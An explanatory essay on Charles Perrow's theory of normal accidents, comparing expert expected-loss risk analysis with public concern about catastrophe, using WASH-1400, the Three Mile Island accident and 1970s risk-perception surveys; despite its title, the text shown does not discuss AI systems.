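# Public "social rationality" and expert cost-benefit analysis in decisions about catastrophic technology: Charles Perrow's argument and its bearing on AI

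## Two ways to judge a dangerous technology

A catastrophic technology is one that can kill a very large number of people or ruin a large area of land in a single accident. Nuclear reactors are the standard example, but chemical plants, genetic engineering and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence have raised the same worry. Economists, engineers and professional risk analysts usually judge such a technology by estimating how often accidents will happen and how much harm each would do, then weighing this against the benefits. Much of the public gives more weight to the worst possible outcome, and also considers who would suffer it, whether the victims had agreed to the danger, and whether the institutions in charge deserve trust. Many experts have taken this difference as a sign that the public does not understand the numbers.

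In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) argued that in some complex technologies, small failures will sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw and cause a serious accident, possibly a catastrophe. He therefore thought that people who fear these technologies are reasoning soundly, and that their "social and cultural rationality" includes considerations that expert calculations leave out.

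Perrow was an organizational sociologist, someone who studies how an organization's structure shapes what the people in it do. His *Curriculum Vitae* (2010) lists two decades of work on hospitals, juvenile correctional institutions and corporations before anything on accidents. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted, and the government commission that investigated asked for his help. Until then he had never thought about industrial accidents, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. He wrote the commission a background paper, "TMI--A Normal Accident", moved to Yale in 1981 and developed the idea into the book, which had been cited more than 12,000 times by the time he died, according to New Haven Independent's *Charles Bryce Perrow, 94* (2019). He also took sides in disputes over nuclear plants. In 1986 he advised a county legislature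 in New York that was trying to stop the Shoreham plant from opening, and in 1989 he did similar work for the Massachusetts attorney general against the Seabrook plant.

### How the experts count

Perrow attacked cost-benefit analysis. In this method, an analyst lists the effects of each option, gives each effect a monetary value, multiplies the values of uncertain effects by their probability, and recommends the option whose benefits exceed its costs by the most.

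The expected loss from a harm is its size multiplied by its probability. A 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $100. Where several outcomes are possible, the analyst multiplies the size of each by its probability and adds the results. The expected loss is an average over many repetitions and may not be an amount that anyone actually loses; in the example, people lose either $1,000 or nothing.

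To include deaths in the same calculation as electricity bills, the analyst needs to assign each death a dollar value. The usual choice is the value of a statistical life, which economists derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one death would be prevented. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million. This doesn't mean that anyone in the group would agree to die for that amount.

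Perrow also wanted decisions to take account of what he called catastrophic potential, which is how bad the worst accident could be, whatever its probability. He defined it as the power "to take the lives of hundreds of people in one blow", and also to leave far more people, perhaps millions, disabled or with fewer years to live, as quoted in Ohio University's *Normal Accidents*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book for a course on entropy. In his later encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he added the contamination of large areas of land. He counted more than 100 deaths among passengers and other users of a system as a catastrophe, but said that a cut-off of 200 would not change his analysis. A sympathetic 1985 review of *Normal Accidents* in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law* criticized the term as a euphemism for a body count. That is partly fair, because Perrow was also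 counting deaths, but he was asking how many people a single accident could kill.

### Two technologies with the same expected loss

Two hypothetical technologies produce the same amount of electricity at the same price. Technology A kills 100 people every year. Technology B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody.

| | Technology A | Technology B |
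|---|---|---|
| Deaths in an ordinary year | 100 | 0 |
| Deaths in the worst year | 100 | 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 1 × 100 = 100 | 0.001 × 100,000 = 100 |
| Yearly cost at $10 million per death | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Chance of no deaths in 40 years | 0% | about 96% |

A plain cost-benefit analysis rates A and B the same. A safety device that removed all the danger from either one would be worth buying at $900 million a year but not at $1.1 billion.

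The example is artificial, but it reflects a real choice. In 1979 Philip Handler, the head of the National Research Council, compared nuclear power with coal by asking whether a very small probability of a very large catastrophe was more or less acceptable than a near certainty of a few deaths every year.

Risk analysts knew that the expected loss hides differences between risks. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), two consultants in the field, called the formula "risk is probability times consequence" misleading because it equates rare large harms with frequent small ones. They preferred to describe a risk by a list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence. From the list, the analyst draws a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much. For A, the curve stays at 1 up to 100 deaths and then drops to zero.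 For B, it stays at 0.001 out to 100,000 deaths. The areas under the two curves are equal, since each is the expected loss, but the curves' shapes make the difference between the two technologies obvious.

However, the curve does not show which to choose. Jackson and Kunreuther (1981), in *Low Probability Events and Determining Acceptable Risk*, drew a similar pair of policies and remarked that risk-averse people will prefer the one with frequent small losses. An analyst can include that preference in the sum by giving large accidents extra weight. For instance, if the analyst raises the number of deaths to the power of 1.2 before multiplying by the probability, B comes out about four times as bad as A. Accident statistics cannot determine the exponent. Somebody has to choose it by judging how much worse it is for people to die together than separately.

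Perrow's first reason for thinking it worse is the harm to the community. He pointed out that risk assessors draw no distinction between 50 people who die on a state's roads over a holiday weekend and 50 who die in a town of 100 downwind of a nuclear plant. The road deaths leave 50 bereaved families in towns that still have their schools, employers and doctors, while the nuclear accident kills half the town. Recovery depends on surviving neighbours and institutions, and an accident on the scale of B could destroy both and perhaps make the land unusable. One could in principle put a price on these losses and add it to the cost of B, but a count of deaths omits them.

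The figure of 100 deaths also doesn't show who the victims are. Perrow sorted accident victims into four groups: the system's operators, its passengers and other users, bystanders, and finally fetuses and future generations. He wrote that, from operators to future generations, the groups get larger and their members receive less compensation for the danger and know less about it. Someone born with an injury from a reactor accident thirty years earlier may never have used any of the reactor's electricity. Assessors who add up costs and benefits for society as a whole routinely ignore who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. Perrow thought this was a large part of what the public objected to.

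Consent also matters. A worker in a dangerous trade has some choice, though Perrow noted that an unemployed person may not feel free to refuse the job. People who live near a reactor have less choice, because reactors and airports are fairly close to every large city and moving elsewhere is not much of an option. Jackson and Kunreuther described the risk from a reactor in economic terms as a public good (or a public bad), which everyone in the area gets in the same amount whether they want it or not. This complicates the use of the value of a statistical life, which is derived from people's choices about their own safety. An analyst who uses it to price the deaths from B is applying a figure from people who had a choice to people who had none.

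The 100 deaths a year from A are recorded in mortality statistics, but the 1 in 1,000 annual chance of disaster from B has to be calculated, because experience is too short to reveal it. If the true chance were 1 in 100, B would still have a 67% chance of running for 40 years without killing anybody, so such a record would be only weak evidence for 1 in 1,000. The nuclear industry had even less relevant experience when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Its reactors had run for some 500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), but fewer than 35 of those came from plants the size of Three Mile Island.

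Uncertainty about the estimate can also raise the expected loss. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident that the probability is 1 in 1,000, but allows a 10% chance that it is ten times higher and a 10% chance that it is ten times lower. The expected loss rises from 100 deaths a year to 181, because the higher probability would add 900 deaths a year, while the lower one would subtract only 90. Once experts account for their uncertainty, their own arithmetic gives a reason to take B more seriously than A, even without any special feeling about catastrophe.

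Experts have sometimes been very unsure of the risks, or should have been. The Ohio University review gives the example of the space shuttle. Managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure on each flight at about 1 in 100,000 or lower, while engineers closer to the hardware thought it was more like 1 in 100 or 1 in 200. The disagreement came to light after the loss of *Challenger* in 1986.

### Why experts want a common measure

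It is still reasonable to calculate the expected loss. As Kaplan and Garrick said, people cannot avoid risk and can only choose between risks. Rejecting B means accepting A, using another source of electricity with its own dangers, or going without the power.

A common measure makes choices about different hazards comparable and can expose inconsistent spending. A government that spends $50 million per life saved on one hazard but refuses to spend $1 million per life on another is letting people die for no reason it could defend to their families, and it may not know this until someone calculates both figures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, suggested spending up to $1,000 to avoid each man-rem of radiation (a unit of dose added up over everyone who receives it). The industry used this figure to complain that the commission ignored its own guideline and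 imposed rules regardless of their cost per man-rem.

With a fixed budget, the measure also shows where the money would save the most lives. If one programme prevents a death for every $1 million and another for every $20 million, $100 million will save 100 people in the first and 5 in the second. John Graham, who directed the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, called choosing the second "statistical murder". The phrase is polemical, but 95 more people would die, even though nobody could identify them.

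Aversion to catastrophe can lead to more deaths on average. Jackson and Kunreuther observed that much of the public may prefer an option with a greater expected loss if they believe it is less likely to end in disaster. If A killed 150 people a year instead of 100 and the country still chose it over B, the country would accept 50 more deaths a year on average, or 2,000 over 40 years, to avoid the chance of losing 100,000 people at once. A reasonable person might well make that choice, but ought to know how many additional deaths to expect from it.

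A person who looks only for catastrophes will miss A. Perrow left "run-of-the-mill pollution" out of his count of victims because he was studying accidents, and the smoke from a power station is part of normal operation. The *Columbia Journal* reviewer thought this a serious weakness in a book so concerned with future generations. The criticism seems right, because coal does much of its harm through routine pollution. Perrow later changed his position somewhat. At 81, he told IEEE Spectrum that engineers could make nuclear plants safer than he had once believed, and that he had become more afraid of the alternative, global warming.

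### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about facts. If ordinary people suspect that the 1 in 1,000 estimate is too optimistic because they have noticed that the experts have an interest in the answer or have been wrong before, their fear contains information, and later accidents can show whether it was justified. Kaplan and Garrick fairly considered one version of this suspicion, from a critic who worried more about accidents nobody had thought of than about those on the analysts' list. They granted that every list is incomplete, but replied that the same is true of every alternative to nuclear power. They added that an analyst can include a category for "other" accidents and estimate its probability from the evidence, including the fact that no such accident has happened yet. Lay judgement has gaps too. Jackson and Kunreuther cited field and laboratory studies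 in which people ignored a danger, even a ruinous one, when its probability seemed low enough, then rushed to protect themselves once it had struck somewhere.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with perfect information, because people who agree on every number can still disagree about whether it is worse to lose a city than to lose the same number of people one at a time. Probe International's *Probability Times Consequence* (1986), a conference paper by a scientist critical of the formula, describes a training in which scientists were taught to correct the public's greater concern with consequences as an irrational and emotional error. If that concern is instead a legitimate value, then the experts' equal weighting of probability and consequence is also a value judgement.

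Jackson and Kunreuther asked "whose definition" of acceptable risk a government should adopt. They said standard economics offered no guidance, because any answer sets one person's gain against another's loss. They found that regulators tended to turn the question into a technical one, such as how much radiation a person at the boundary of a plant may receive.

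## How experts calculated nuclear risk, and what happened at Three Mile Island, 1969–1984

To decide whether a reactor is safe enough, a regulator needs some idea of how much danger people will accept. Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to infer this from the public's past behaviour. According to Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Starr believed that experts' excessive caution had produced a generation of "nuclear hypochondriacs", and he wanted to win the public over by comparing the risks and benefits of many technologies. His 1969 paper in *Science* helped start the field of risk analysis.

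Starr's method, revealed preference, comes from economics, where researchers infer what people value from what they choose. Starr applied it to a whole society. He estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit per person for a range of activities, then looked for a pattern in the levels of risk Americans already lived with. He had to assume that accident records would show a consistent pattern, and that the preferences behind it would last long enough to guide decisions about new technologies.

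Starr found that the public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. A person may accept a danger from skiing, for instance, that they would never accept from a power station. He also found that the accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so an activity that brought twice the benefit could be eight times as dangerous and still be accepted.

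These figures depended heavily on how the data were analyzed. In *Revealed Preferences* (1975), Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data for an International Atomic Energy Agency research project. Part of his evidence for the third power was that miners earned more in more dangerous mines. But a miner in a perfectly safe mine would still earn something, and when Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as pay for the work itself, the rest of the wage rose in simple proportion to the risk. For voluntary activities in general, the best fit was the 1.8th power. For involuntary ones it was about the sixth, based on only three data points. The two lines crossed, so no single ratio such as 1,000 could describe the gap between them. The benefit estimates also varied with the method. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

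Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control affected how much risk people would accept, and others who cited Starr's numbers left out the caveats he had attached. Starr was an engineer who wanted to reassure people with numbers, but all that survives is his rough observation that acceptance depends on more than the number of deaths.

Even a perfect fit would not have shown that people consented to the risks they tolerated. People may put up with a danger because they don't know about it or can't remove it, and the accident statistics would be the same if they had consented. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the records show the actual level of risk but not what people believed it was at the time.

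The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made the point about choice in a newspaper column in January 1970. He could pay extra for safe wiring and take care of his appliances, so his spending fairly measured how much he valued protection from ordinary electrical accidents. He could not buy protection from a reactor accident in the same way, and wrote, "I am not sure where I could emigrate."

Lederberg also objected to one of Starr's sample calculations. Starr associated conventional electricity with four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. If a reactor catastrophe caused ten fatal cancers, a reactor could have a catastrophe every two and a half years without exceeding that death rate. In Starr's calculation, the owners would need a stricter limit to protect their investment, since the plant had to last at least 30 years. Lederberg was more worried about the estimate of ten cancers,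 because nobody knew whether the fallout would cause 5 or 500.

### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Starr's comparison needed an estimate of the risk from reactors, and nobody had a credible one. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor-year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1960s one contractor estimated one major accident in 500 years of operation. A second estimate was far more optimistic, implying, by Wellock's comparison, perhaps one major accident in a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs.

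For a while the commission didn't need a good estimate of how likely a disaster was, because it relied on the containment building to hold in any radioactivity. In 1966 its advisers realized that the melting core of a large reactor might break through the containment. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled that the industry could then no longer claim that a disaster was impossible, only that it was extremely unlikely, and it needed a calculation to support this.

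The commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to produce one. His project took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the work when it was formed in January 1975, published the *Reactor Safety Study* later that year. The study, usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first probabilistic risk assessment of its kind, an attempt to estimate how often a whole reactor would fail by combining the failure rates of its parts.

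The analyst starts with an event that could damage the reactor, such as a burst pipe or a loss of cooling water. An event tree then maps what could happen next. The tree splits at each safety system into one branch where the system works and one where it fails, and every path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged one.

To find the chance that a safety system fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which starts with the failure and works backwards to its possible causes. Bell Labs devised the method in 1962 for the American ballistic missile programme. If either of two faults is enough to stop a pump, the analyst adds their probabilities, which is accurate enough when both are small. If the system fails only when two pumps both fail, the analyst multiplies the pumps' probabilities of failure, provided that one failure does not make the other more likely.

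In an example with invented numbers, a reactor loses its main water supply once a year. It has two emergency pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, so both fail 1 time in 10,000. There is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a power failure that stops both pumps, so the emergency system's total chance of failure is 1 in 5,000. If one last backup fails 1 time in 100, this path leads to a melted core about once in 500,000 years. The analyst repeats this calculation for every path that ends in a melted core and adds up the results.

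Rasmussen's team estimated that a real reactor would have about 1 core melt in 20,000 years of operation, according to the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG). With the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980, that means one core melt somewhere in the country every 200 years on average, or an 18% chance of at least one in 40 years. Perrow later wrote that the study had found core melts "virtually impossible", according to extracts on a reading blog, *normal accidents, Charles Perrow, 1999* (2022), but that isn't a fair description of an 18% chance.

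The team did think deaths were very unlikely. They expected much of the radioactivity from a melted core to be trapped in the soil under the plant, and thought only an unusual combination of failures, weather and location would kill many people. They put an individual's chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion per year, against 1 in 2 million for lightning and 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. In the executive summary they included a graph of how often various events would kill a given number of people, with a curve for 100 reactors beside one for meteorites. The meteorite comparison became the best-known part of the study.

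However, the graph counted only people who would die soon after the accident. Edwards, a critic of the industry, writes in *All About Meltdowns* that the study estimated 3,300 prompt deaths and 45,000 fatal cancers over the following 50 years for a very severe accident. The team said it left out delayed deaths because nobody had comparable data for the other hazards. This is a reasonable technical excuse, but a reader who saw only the graph would have missed more than nine-tenths of the deaths in that accident.

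The team did not judge whether the risk was acceptable. They wrote that this decision belonged to "a broader segment of society" than the people who had done the study.

The summary gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction, a very narrow range for accidents that had never happened. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now says the summary presented the numbers with more confidence than the underlying work supported. Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 the commission set up an outside review under the physicist Harold Lewis. In September 1978 his group concluded that the uncertainties were "in general, greatly understated", as Knowledge (XXG) quotes it. The group was criticizing the study's confidence, and the true risk might have been either lower or higher than Rasmussen's estimate. In January 1979, two months before the accident at Three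 Mile Island, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, part of what Wellock calls a "partial rejection" of the study.

### Thirteen seconds at Three Mile Island

The plant had two separate water loops. Water in the primary loop, kept under high pressure, absorbed heat from the reactor core. It passed this heat to the secondary loop, where the water boiled and the steam drove a turbine. Feedwater pumps kept the secondary loop supplied.

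On 28 March 1979, perhaps a cupful of water leaked from a seal in the equipment that purified the secondary water. This probably caused a false signal, and the feedwater pumps stopped. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the valves on their lines were closed. According to the Ohio University review, workers had shut them during maintenance two days earlier and nobody had reopened them. The operators confirmed that the pumps were running, but no water was getting through. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that could have alerted them, and nobody noticed the closed valves for eight minutes.

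With nothing carrying heat away, the reactor shut down automatically. Control rods dropped into the core and stopped the chain reaction, but the radioactive material left in the fuel kept producing heat. Pressure in the primary loop rose until a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed once the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and radioactive cooling water poured out.

A light on the control panel indicated that the valve had closed. The company had installed the light after the same valve failed earlier, but Perrow pointed out in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that it had saved money on it. The light showed only whether the control system had sent the valve a signal to close, not whether the valve had moved.

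These four failures (the lost feedwater, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light) all happened within thirteen seconds. The relief valve then stayed open for 140 minutes and let out 32,000 gallons, about a third of the coolant.

The operators made things worse, for reasons that made sense in the control room. Pumps had started injecting cold water into the core at high pressure, but the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam that absorbs shocks in the primary loop. The operators had been trained never to let this tank "go solid", or fill completely, because a shock could then break the pipes. No instrument measured the water level in the core. The rising level in the pressurizer and a relief valve that was apparently closed suggested that the system had too much water, so the operators cut the injection to about half. But steam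 was forming in the core and distorting the readings, and the core was running short of water.

Other information should have changed the operators' minds, but they had reasons to distrust it. So many alarms were going off that they had to silence some. The computer printout fell an hour and a half behind. When hydrogen from the damaged fuel exploded in the containment building, an operator dismissed the pressure spike as a possible instrument fault, and some of the instruments were faulty. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what was wrong. Over half the core melted, although Perrow still believed when he wrote his 1981 article that it had only been damaged.

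The President's commission on the accident blamed the operators above all. The Essex Corporation, a consultant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, blamed the design of the equipment, the way it presented information, and the procedures and training. Perrow agreed with Essex, and an earlier case of the same mistake supports him. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. They avoided a similar accident because the plant was running at 9% of capacity and they soon found the valve.

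An engineer from Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, investigated and proposed warning every plant with similar equipment. His colleagues were still debating the proposal when the Three Mile Island accident happened, partly because some feared that leaving the pumps on would make the system go solid. The company sent out the warning after the accident, but some months later the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the company changed them back to a version closer to the old ones. It seems harsh to blame the operators for choosing the wrong action when the manufacturer's own experts could not settle on the right one at their desks.

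But the same history counts against Perrow's claim that such accidents are impossible to anticipate. Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had described the sequence of events, including the operators' mistake with the pumps, in a report that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received in November 1977. The same kind of relief valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants. Perrow replied that warnings are easy to recognize only afterwards. The commission was receiving some 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no reasonable system for analysing them, and the engineers who gave the memos a low priority were busy with things that looked more urgent. This explains why the warnings went unheeded, but it hardly shows that nobody could have heeded them. The people in the control room could not understand the accident, but it should have been much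 less of a surprise to the industry.

### Perrow's explanation

None of the four failures would have been serious alone. Three had happened before, and the plant had a way to deal with each of them. Perrow concluded that the way the failures combined caused the accident. He called this a normal accident, or a system accident, and contrasted it with the much more common component failure accident, in which a part breaks and people can understand what follows. By "normal" he meant that the possibility of such an accident is built into the system, not that it happens often. Death is normal in the same sense, although each of us dies only once.

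According to Perrow, two properties make a system prone to these accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. A system can be large without being complex in this sense. An assembly line may have thousands of parts, but a breakdown in the middle has obvious effects further along. In a chemical plant, waste heat from one stage may warm an earlier one, so a fault in the later stage can affect the earlier one. Parts that were never designed to interact can also do so just because they are close together. Perrow's example was an oil tanker that scraped a wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where an oil tank met the pump room. Oil leaked into the pump room and from there into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded.

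The other property is tight coupling, which is the absence of slack. Processes can't be delayed, steps must happen in a fixed order, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. At Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry two or three minutes after losing their feedwater. In some other manufacturers' designs this took 15 or 30 minutes, which would give operators much more time to work out which instruments to believe.

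Perrow treated the two properties as separate, which gave him a chart with four quadrants. These are some of the examples he placed in it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, trade schools, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

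A dam can fail catastrophically, and there is little anyone can do once it starts, but engineers can usually understand why. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but if a lecturer is ill, someone else can take the class or the students can wait a week. Only systems in the top right quadrant have both confusing interactions and too little time to sort them out.

The chart has no units, and Perrow placed each system by judgement. This makes the theory hard to test, because someone who already knows about a bad accident can find complexity and tight coupling in its history. He did give fairly concrete signs to look for, such as whether operators get their information directly and whether one piece of equipment serves several purposes. He also thought systems could move on the chart. Air traffic control, for example, became less tightly coupled when separation rules and narrow routes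 kept aircraft apart. So his claim that accidents are inevitable applies to a system's existing design, and redesign is one way to change that.

Adding safety devices is a less reliable solution. Engineers protect against failure through redundancy, giving each important part a backup, but a backup adds parts and connections that can also fail. One Ranger spacecraft reached the moon without power because a short circuit in a testing device had drained the supply. In 1980 the American missile-warning centre was continuously sending a test message to confirm that its lines to command posts were open. The message had the same format as a real warning but gave the number of missiles as zero. When a 46-cent chip failed and replaced the zeros with other numbers, bomber crews started their engines. The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island is a similar case, because the operators might have been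 more suspicious of the valve if there had been no light.

These examples show that redundancy can cause accidents, but not that it causes more than it prevents. Books rarely describe the accidents that backups prevent. Judging whether another backup is worthwhile would require comparing the failures it would cause with those it would prevent, and the answer may well differ between systems.

Perrow also thought that a system in the top right quadrant needs two incompatible kinds of management. Tight coupling requires centralization, because there is no time to argue, a wrong move in one place quickly affects the others, and only people at the top see the whole system. But complexity requires decentralization, because the people closest to an odd reading are most likely to work out what it means, and they need the freedom to depart from the rules. Perrow found no clear solution except a massive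 and inefficient redesign. High reliability theorists later argued that some organizations manage both.

The accident gives some support to each side of the dilemma. The automatic injection would have kept water over the core if the operators had left it alone, which favours central rules and automation. But the rule against going solid was also a central rule, and the newcomer found the problem by questioning what everyone else had accepted.

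### What the calculation leaves out

A probabilistic risk assessment adds up the estimated probabilities of the accident paths that analysts have included. It effectively assigns a probability of zero to any path they left out. More accurate failure rates for pumps and valves can't correct this, because they only improve the estimates for paths already in the model.

No one can draw every path. The operators at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves make 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, without counting the order in which they fail or anything other than valves. Almost all these combinations are harmless, but someone has to recognize the few dangerous ones. The industry trained its operators for the accidents its designers had planned for, which usually had a single main cause. Perrow thought that ordinary people who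 mutter "accidents will happen" were closer to the truth than the experts.

Analysts had known for years that multiplying probabilities could give badly wrong estimates. In the late 1960s, manufacturers had to estimate the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed, and General Electric put it at less than 1 in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the Atomic Energy Commission, called this "nonsense". E. P. Epler, a consultant to the commission's safety committee, thought the shutdown system would fail about once in 1,000 attempts. He had allowed for common causes, which are single events that disable several backups at once, such as an electrical fire or a manufacturing defect. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany.

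Analysts can include common causes in the calculation, often without knowing in advance what the cause will be. In the earlier example, the two emergency pumps each fail 1 time in 100. Suppose maintenance records show that in one out of ten of those failures, the other pump is out too. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 1,000, whether the reason is a fire, a bad batch of bearings or a worker who closed both valves for the same test and forgot to reopen them. If analysts use this figure instead of the earlier 1 in 10,000 and still count the power failure separately, the estimated frequency of a core melt along that path rises from once in 500,000 years to about once in 91,000.

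This answers a good part of Perrow's objection. It works best for similar parts that do the same job, where there are records of joint failures. It helps much less with different kinds of parts that nobody thought were connected, such as a water purifier, a repair tag and a relief valve.

The analysts' other reply was that they learn from incidents. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox arranged for its reactors to shut down whenever the turbine stopped, so that they depended less on the relief valve. Analysts can also add the new sequence of failures from each accident to their event trees. Wellock argues that WASH-1400 had already identified the main weaknesses behind Three Mile Island, and that this restored its reputation. If he is right, the study identified where reactors were vulnerable better than it estimated how often they would fail. To get the probability right, the analysts would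 also have needed to include a sequence in which trained operators turn down the emergency cooling because they think there is too much water.

Counting accidents is another way to check the total, and it doesn't require imagining any interactions. If Rasmussen's figure of 1 in 20,000 was correct, the chance of at least one core melt in the industry's first 500 reactor-years was only about 2.5%. One melt in 500 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000, which puts Rasmussen's estimate at the optimistic edge. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because he was estimating complete melts and the one at Three Mile Island was partial. Even so, the accident was a good reason to suspect that his estimate was too low, though a single event could not show by how much.

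## What surveys found the public weighs, 1978–1987

Starr had tried to infer the public's preferences from accident statistics. Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues, psychologists at Decision Research in Eugene, Oregon, asked people directly. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), they gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organization, a list of 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The members judged each item's risk and benefit, and how much risk would be acceptable.

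Starr's method assumed that society had arrived, by trial and error, at a roughly optimal balance between risks and benefits. *How safe is safe enough?* reports that the League members disagreed. They thought most current risks were too high and saw little relation between an item's risk and its benefits. They would, as Starr had claimed, accept more risk from an activity with greater benefits. Starr had also singled out voluntariness as the main influence on how much risk people accept. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein reviewed this and later surveys and found that familiarity, control, fairness, knowledge and the potential for catastrophe seemed to matter too.

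### Lay people and experts rate the same list

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein then compared lay people with experts in *Rating the Risks* (1979). The lay people were 40 League members, 30 college students and 25 members of the Active Club, a community-service organization of business and professional people. The 15 experts came from around the country and assessed risks professionally. They included an economist, a biologist and a government regulator of hazardous materials.

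Everyone ranked the 30 items by risk of death. They gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so a 200 meant 20 times as risky. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 items and compared them with the ratings. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a group's ratings rose exactly in line with annual deaths, and 0 no such relation.

| Group | Number of people | Rank of nuclear power (1 = riskiest) | Correlation of ratings with annual deaths |
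|---|---|---|---|
| League of Women Voters | 40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Students | 30 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Active Club | 25 | 8 | 0.56 |
| Experts | 15 | 20 | 0.92 |

The experts evidently took "risk" to mean annual deaths. They rated X-rays, surgery, swimming and electric power riskier than the lay groups did, and rated police work, mountain climbing and nuclear power much less risky.

The lay groups also differed from one another. The Active Club ranked nuclear power much lower than the other two groups did, and considered pesticides and spray cans relatively safe. So only two of the three lay groups fit the widely quoted finding that the public ranks nuclear power first and experts rank it twentieth.

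### Few deaths in most years, thousands in a bad one

The lower correlations might have arisen because lay people didn't know how many deaths each activity caused. To check this, the researchers asked League members and students to estimate the deaths from each item in an average year. Both groups gave nuclear power the lowest estimate of all 30 items, although they had rated it the riskiest, so their fear of reactors did not come from a belief that reactors were killing many people.

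The researchers then asked how many times more people would die if next year were particularly disastrous. The answer was a small multiple for most items but typically around 100 for nuclear power, and some people gave much higher multiples. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over 25% implied at least 100,000.

*Rating the Risks* contrasts these figures with the 3,300 prompt deaths estimated for the worst credible accident in Rasmussen's *Reactor Safety Study*. Rasmussen's team put the odds against such an accident in the next year, with 100 reactors running, at about 2,000,000 to 1. But the comparison leaves out the study's estimate of 45,000 later cancer deaths, which makes the public look more extreme than it was. A respondent who counted those deaths could answer 10,000 without contradicting the study. Respondents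 who expected 100,000 or more deaths still gave at least twice the study's total.

The experts were therefore estimating how many people an activity kills per year, while many lay people were also considering how many it could kill in a disaster. Better statistics on annual deaths would not settle the disagreement, because the League members and students already believed that nuclear power killed very few people in an average year.

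However, these answers can't show whether respondents gave catastrophes extra weight or thought a catastrophe was fairly likely, because the question about a disastrous year left out how likely such a year was. Suppose someone expects 20 deaths from nuclear power in an ordinary year and 100,000 in a disastrous one, and thinks one year in 50 will be disastrous. That averages about 2,000 deaths a year, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary year, so this person could give nuclear power a high risk rating by the experts' own method. Opponents of nuclear power do seem to have thought this way to some extent. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes surveys in which they expected a serious reactor accident within their lifetimes, with hundreds of thousands or even millions of deaths.

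### Dread and the unknown

All four groups also rated the 30 items on nine scales. Five covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether those exposed understand it, whether scientists understand it and whether it is new. The other four covered whether the harm is immediate or delayed, whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

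Nuclear power came out at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, seemed more voluntary, more familiar, less catastrophic and much less dreadful. The experts' average ratings on the nine scales were similar to everyone else's, but none of the nine had any relation to how risky the experts thought an item was. In other words, the experts largely agreed with the public about what nuclear power was like. They disagreed about whether those features made it riskier. (The dread scale is weaker evidence of agreement, since it asked how people in general feel and an expert could report that the public dreaded reactors without sharing the feeling.)

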